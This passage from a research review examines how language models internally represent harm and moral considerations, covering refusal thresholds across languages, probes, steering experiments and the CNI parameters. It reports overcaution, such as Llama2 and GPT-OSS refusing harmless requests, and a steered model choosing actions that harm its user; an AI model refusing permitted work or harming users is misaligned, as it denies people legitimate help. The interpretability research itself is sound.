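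Kompella and Mahajan found a larger harm signal in English (37.4) than in the other languages (22 to 25), and a probe detected harm about 7 percentage points more accurately in English. These data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that uneven refusal across languages is not a failure to detect harm, because a signal can have the same direction in every language and still be too weak in some of them to trigger a refusal.

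### Signal strength and threshold

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found direct evidence that models' internal harm signal is weaker in languages with very little presence on the web. They tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a large web presence and 43.9% in languages with very little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A harm direction derived from the first group still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second, usually well. But harmful requests had lower harm scores in the second group, so fewer reached the range in which the models refused.

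The paper's title is therefore too strong, since lower scores are a change in the representation. The results do show that the harm information was not missing altogether. Adding the harm direction restored many refusals, and the languages with the weakest signals needed more of it.

Refusal rates cannot identify this problem, as a simple example shows. Suppose a language model refuses whenever its harm signal exceeds a threshold, and the signal varies around the averages below with a standard deviation of 1.

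| Invented case | Average signal, harmless | Average signal, harmful | Threshold | Harmless refused | Harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 16% | 93% |
| Higher threshold | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 2% | 69% |
| Weaker signal | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2% | 69% |

The last two cases have identical refusal rates, so sending more requests can't distinguish them. Likewise, a model that refuses often may have a strong harm signal or a low threshold. The behavioural criterion c therefore describes the threshold only relative to the signal, and researchers need activations to tell which of the two has moved.

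According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the study of obfuscated requests, a model with a damaged representation of harm needs more or better safety data, while a model that fails to use an intact representation needs the link between harm and refusal repaired. The researchers tried to determine with a probe which failure had occurred, but withdrew the result because the probe did not meet their standard of evidence.

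Refusal can also change while the harm signal stays almost the same. When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests, the harm scores of new harmful requests hardly changed. A refusal benchmark would show a large loss of safety in such a model, but it couldn't show that the model still distinguished the requests internally.

Some refusals may not come from the harm signal. Lowering the threshold makes a model refuse the harmless requests with the highest harm scores first, but the harmless requests that Llama2 refused had clearly low scores. It may have refused them because of their wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and compared what remained with harmless requests. The harmless requests that models refused were closer in activation space to these remnants than the ones they accepted, which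 fits the idea that models learn to associate ordinary phrases with refusal.

In reasoning models, what the model writes before answering also affects whether it refuses. When GPT-OSS's reasoning began with an argument that the request would help someone do harm, the model refused all seven harmless requests that Reblitz-Richardson tested. Its first reading of a request therefore doesn't determine its response. An over-refusal rate would combine these refusals with those caused by wording or a low threshold.

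### What the internal measurements depend on

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a probe to detect harm in one component of Falcon-Mamba, whose architecture differs from that of the other models in this section. The harmful and harmless requests were worded so similarly that a probe of surface features scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The harm probe still separated them, so it was relying on content, but the component did not control refusal. The harm signals in *SafeDepth* and the medical study are likewise evidence that information about harm is present, not that it contributes to refusal.

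The results also change with the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the harm and refusal directions throughout Llama-3.1-8B. The two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27, so a study that reported only one layer could have found either result. A similar separation appeared in five model families, but in Sarvam the directions stayed nearly perpendicular at every layer.

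Even the names of the directions are not standard. Aziz and colleagues calculated their "harmfulness" direction in the same way that Arditi and colleagues calculated a "refusal" direction, and from a nearby position, the final token of the input. Their direction carries information about harm, because it separates harmful from harmless requests even in languages where the models often fail to refuse. But interfering with it also reduces refusal, so it may combine the harmfulness and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues tried to separate.

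Every direction also depends on the examples that define it, called the contrast set. Zhao and colleagues tested their harm score as a detector on offensive texts unlike the requests that defined the direction. The version based on Qwen2 detected 39.5% of the hateful texts. After the researchers added about 50 hateful examples to the contrast set, it detected 91.9%. A low harm score may therefore mean that a request differs from the examples, not that the model treats it as harmless. Like refusal benchmarks, the usual contrast sets don't vary norms and consequences independently, so they cannot show which of these the harm signal represents.

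Arditi and colleagues steered open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the later steering and exchange experiments above used models with at most 30 billion, and most had 7 or 8 billion. Zhao and colleagues present their result as proof that separate encoding can occur, not as a full account of how models encode harm. Outside researchers cannot repeat the tests on commercial models whose activations they cannot record. A model's own activations also would not explain refusals that come from a separate classifier, as many of Claude Opus 5's do.

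## Whether the parameters track internal computation

A harm signal inside a model does not show whether the model responds to norms or to consequences. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tried to find separate internal signals for the two.

### Two directions for two ways of asking

Shi took everyday scenarios from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101 and asked about them in two ways. A rule question states a norm and asks whether the action is acceptable given that norm. A consequence question asks whether the action is acceptable considering "the outcomes and effects on those involved". For each kind of question, the correct answer was "acceptable" half the time and "unacceptable" the other half, which gave a 2×2 design with 180 training examples per combination.

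Three models answered the questions. Shi recorded their activations at the last token of each prompt and trained two probes, one to distinguish rule questions from consequence questions and the other to distinguish the two verdicts. Each probe defines a direction in activation space, and the table shows how an example's position along that direction correlates with its framing or verdict.

| Model | Framing direction and framing | Framing direction and verdict | Verdict direction and verdict | Between the two directions |
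|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

Shi concludes that the models do not place framing and verdict on a single scale of strictness. The data support this, but the signals separate less cleanly than the correlations suggest. The correlations come from the same 720 examples that trained the probes, and each example has at least 3,584 activations. With more activations than examples, a probe can separate almost any two groups it trains on. The near-zero correlation between the directions also follows largely from the design. If one direction separates the framings, the other separates the verdicts and all four combinations are equally common, the examples' positions along the two directions will be almost uncorrelated.

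Better evidence is that both probes correctly classified all 240 new examples from the same collections. The verdicts came from the collections, however, and Qwen's answers matched them in only 61.3% of cases. The verdict direction therefore does not just represent the answer that the model is about to give.

### Steering and the conflict pairs

Shi then added the framing direction to Qwen's activations or subtracted it, and measured the change in the log-odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable". Each row below covers 60 examples.

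| Question | Correct verdict | Steering | Mean change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Acceptable | +60 | +2.03 |
| Rule | Unacceptable | +60 | +2.88 |
| Consequence | Acceptable | −60 | −0.64 |
| Consequence | Unacceptable | −60 | −1.38 |

A change of 2.03 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.6. At a lower strength, the framing direction moved the log-odds by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions, so its effect is probably not just the result of disturbing the model in general.

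Shi steered the two framings in opposite directions, so the opposite signs in the table do not show that steering affects them differently. According to Shi, positive steering raised the log-odds of "acceptable" for all four combinations, which looks like a general push toward that answer. But a separate comparison of layers gives different figures for the same layer and strength. In that comparison, rule questions with the verdict "acceptable" moved by −1.08 instead of +2.03, while the matching consequence questions moved by +0.92, which would be evidence of an effect specific to framing. Shi does not explain the discrepancy.

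Shi's main argument against a general push rests on ten pairs of newly written questions, in which the rule and the consequences lead to opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a drug that both a child and a 70-year-old need. Giving it to the 70-year-old, who was on the waiting list first, is acceptable under a first-come, first-served rule but not if the aim is to save the most years of life. Steering raised Qwen's accuracy on the rule questions from 4 out of 10 to 7 out of 10. It changed no answers on the consequence questions, where accuracy stayed at 8 out of 10.

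Yet the log-odds on the consequence questions also rose, by 2.61. Shi grants that the model may already have been too confident on those questions for any answer to change. In the doctor example, the correct answer to the rule question is "acceptable", so a general push toward that word would also correct an error. Three changed answers are too few to settle the matter. If steering were equally likely to change an answer under either framing, a split at least as uneven as three changes to none would occur about 21% of the time.

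### Phrasing or moral content

The framing direction may encode the wording of the question. Shi compared the probe with a keyword detector and two classifiers that only count words or word pairs. The new items in the last column use wording that does not appear in the training data.

| Method | Accuracy on the source collections | Accuracy on 32 new items |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 1.000 | 0.594 |
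| Keyword detector | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| Counts of single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Counts of word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |

The probe classified 19 of the 32 new items correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. Its accuracy was 0.094 higher than the stronger word-count classifier's, a difference of three items. Shi reports this difference as 0.156, which is the probe's advantage over the weaker classifier.

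Shi also trained the probe with one source left out and tested it on that source. Accuracy was at least 0.90 for three sources but 0.517 for the deontology questions from ETHICS, where both framings begin with the same phrase and differ only at the end. When prompts did not specify a framing, the direction had almost no correlation with the model's style of reasoning (−0.056).

A stronger check is to change the suspect words while keeping the content the same. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) applied this check to 91 internal features of Llama-3.2-1B that had seemed to respond to moral content. A feature here is a recurring pattern of activation that a separate program learns to extract. The features mostly responded to the changed word rather than the content. Their average activation rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral prompts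 when the last word became "morally", and fell from 0.150 to 0.007 on moral prompts when the last word became "typically".

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in probes for five ethical frameworks, including deontology and utilitarianism. The probes' predictions changed when the researchers reworded scenarios without changing their meaning. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B but did not make its answers more accurate.

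### Why sensitivity to framing is narrower than C and N

Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to how a question is posed. In the CNI dilemmas, the facts change while the question stays the same, apart from details of the action. A model could therefore perfectly distinguish questions about outcomes from questions about rules and still have a C of 0, if it gave the same answer whether the action saved lives or prevented stomach cramps. Separate processes for C and N would have to respond to the outcomes and norms in the scenario, and each would have to influence the choice.

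Liga and colleagues provide more direct evidence from attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each of 14 models, they tested ten heads that had influenced earlier moral verdicts. They used pairs of phrases such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child", copied one head's output at a time from the better version into the worse one, and measured how much this changed the model's verdict.

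These heads carried the same share of the total effect for moral norms as for norms of etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). When the prompt did not contain "morally", they carried a similar share for phrases that described something good or bad happening to a person and involved no conduct to evaluate. The same heads help to evaluate both conduct and outcomes, so C and N are less likely to depend on entirely separate mechanisms. But none of the phrases put a norm in conflict with a consequence, so the heads could still combine two separate signals.

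### Testing the parameters by intervention

Selective influence, which psychologists test by changing what people think about, has a more direct counterpart in language models. A researcher could:

1. Estimate C, N and I from a model's choices in many dilemmas, sampled at a temperature above zero.
2. Use half of the scenarios to find an internal representation that might correspond to one parameter.
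3. Alter that representation while the model answers the other half.
4. Estimate the parameters again and check whether only the matching one changed.

Researchers can choose the representation in step 2 without using contrasting prompts. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a vector from contrasting prompts hardly changed the Gemma model's risky choices, while vectors fitted to estimates of its behaviour changed them in both directions. A candidate representation of C could likewise come from activations that predict how much the model's choices depend on consequences.

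The table shows how hypothetical interventions would affect a model with C = 0.20, N = 0.50 and I = 0.50. "Yes" always means acting.

| Effect of the intervention | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Consequences decide more often | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Norms decide more often | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
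| Reluctance to act falls | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "Yes" becomes likelier when neither norms nor consequences decide | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A quarter of all answers become an automatic "yes" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Half of all answers become random | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

If three different interventions produced the three results below the baseline, each parameter would have a matching internal process. But a shift toward the word "yes" can look like a fall in the reluctance to act. If the shift affects only the answers that neither norms nor consequences decide, the two changes produce identical rates, and more data from this wording cannot separate them. This is realistic because the form of a question influences models most when they are nearly undecided.

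Researchers can separate the two explanations by also asking every question in reverse, so that "yes" means doing nothing. If the intervention made the model less reluctant to act, the value of I would be 0.25 under both wordings. If it made the model favour "yes", I would be 0.25 under the original wording and 0.75 under the reversed one. Researchers would have to repeat the intervention under both wordings. *Do No Harm*, an online post about two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, reports that recasting dilemmas around inaction changed both the answers and the effect of steering.

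The last row shows why random directions are a necessary control. Steering that only disrupts the model lowers C and N, which could be mistaken for damage to moral processing without a comparison. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a case in which a direction's name could mislead, because a random direction had a similar effect. Steering toward "sadness" led a model to choose two actions that harmed the user in 39.6% and 24.3% of trials, compared with 35.6% and 26.7% for a random direction.

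### The right signal and the wrong intervention

Even if a model has a separate signal for consequences, adding to it may not change C alone. Suppose a direction represents the judgment that benefits exceed costs, and a researcher adds it in every dilemma. The model would then treat p2 like p1 and p4 like p3, so the baseline rates would become 0.40, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.80. All three parameters would change, to C = 0, N = 0.40 and I = 0.33.

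C describes how much the signal influences the choice, so the researcher needs to strengthen or weaken that influence. Sauter and Schirmer came closer to this by using steering to change how far added context moved an answer, but they did not estimate C, N or I.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses mediation analysis to examine how steering changes a model's tendency to abstain from answering. The analysis separates changes in the model's confidence from changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. A similar analysis could separate a change in how a model assesses the consequences from a change in how much weight it gives them.

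The order of the tree affects the result too. In the table above, when consequences decide more often, only C changes if the tree puts consequences first. If it puts norms first, the same rates imply that C rises from 0.33 to 0.57 and N falls from 0.40 to 0.30. Researchers would therefore need to choose the order before they intervene. Interventions could also provide the first good evidence about the order, since all orders fit ordinary choices equally well. If a range of interventions each moved only one parameter under one order but several under another, that would favour the order with the single changes as a description of the computation.

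### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have estimated C, N and I before and after an intervention on a model's activations. Wu and Deng estimated all three but changed only the social setting. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) steered three models toward utilitarian or deontological reasoning, but their main measures record which theory a response names. That can change while the model's choice stays the same, so these measures cannot show a change in C or N.

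Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, did run a test of this kind, with two parameters and no moral content. They asked whether it was wise to use a tool in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. A fixed rule scored each use from −3 to 3, according to how much closer it would bring the situation to normal. They then fitted the curve

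P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(score − τ))).

The slope *a* measures sensitivity, or how strongly the answers depend on the score. The criterion τ is the score at which the model answers "yes" half the time, so a lower τ means the model is more ready to act.

Dong and colleagues steered four models toward acting and trained a copy of each to imitate its steered version. The criterion (τ) moved toward acting in all four, and sensitivity (a) did not change significantly. In Qwen3-8B, τ fell from 2.33 to −2.11, while a went from 0.47 to 0.55. Training copies to imitate models steered in a random direction moved τ at most a fifth as far.

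This is good evidence that readiness to say "yes" (the criterion) can change separately from sensitivity, although Dong and colleagues had chosen steering strengths that kept sensitivity nearly constant. Training the models on correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the criterion.

They also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", and most of the shift changed sign, so it was mainly a preference for "yes", which could be mistaken for a change in I. Part of the shift probably had another cause, because on two benchmarks without yes–no answers, two of the models became more willing to act than they did after imitating a version that simply favoured "yes".

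*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) is another precedent. It estimates models' aversion to losses in gambles with and without steering toward fear. Such a comparison can show that an intervention changes one parameter, but not that it leaves the others unchanged.

### What a failure would mean

One failed intervention on C, N or I would prove little, because a model may encode the same information in several places. Shi gives this explanation for why removing the framing and verdict directions had almost no selective effect. It would be more informative if many well-controlled interventions always moved several parameters together.

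A defender of the CNI model could reply that its parameters were meant to describe behaviour, not parts of a mechanism. A car's fuel consumption is useful for planning a journey, although no part of the engine corresponds to it. In 2017, Gawronski and colleagues presented the model as a way to identify the processes underlying moral judgments, while Gawronski and Ng's later review describes it as quantifying sensitivities in responses. Only the first description requires the intervention test to succeed.

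Parameters that are read only as descriptions of responses still have to predict new responses to be useful. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested this for a model of how people and language models gather information. The model's fitted parameters predicted new choices better than a baseline of choice frequencies in all 38 comparisons, and the fitting procedure recovered known parameters from simulated data. Estimates of C and N predict people's answers to further dilemmas, but nobody seems to have shown this for language models.

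A sceptic could reply that C, N and I are only names for patterns in four response rates. When the tree fits exactly, C is p1 − p2, so saying that p1 is higher than p2 because C is high only repeats the observation. If no process in the model corresponds to C, there is little reason to expect its value to stay the same when the wording changes, or to carry over from dilemmas to refusals. The arbitrary order of the tree supports the sceptic, because a parameter that is 0.20 under one order and 0.33 under another cannot be a single internal probability.

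The sceptic's conclusion would be too strong if the tree's equations were at fault. The baseline rates in the table of interventions also fit a logistic regression exactly. In that regression, the log-odds of acting start at −1.39 and rise by 0.98 if benefits exceed costs and by 1.79 if a norm prescribes the action. Suppose the language model decides this way, and steering adds 1 to the starting value. The rates become 0.64, 0.40, 0.92 and 0.80, and the regression correctly shows that only the general preference for acting has changed. But the best-fitting CNI estimates become C = 0.16, N = 0.38 and I = 0.14, so all three parameters appear to have changed.

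In that case, consequences and norms would have separate influences inside the model, and the failure would be evidence against only the tree. Researchers should therefore fit both models before and after each intervention. They would also need far more data than the 48 standard dilemmas provide, which is twelve answers to each version. With the rates above, the CNI model's test of fit would need about 170 independent answers to each version to have a 50% chance of detecting the problem.
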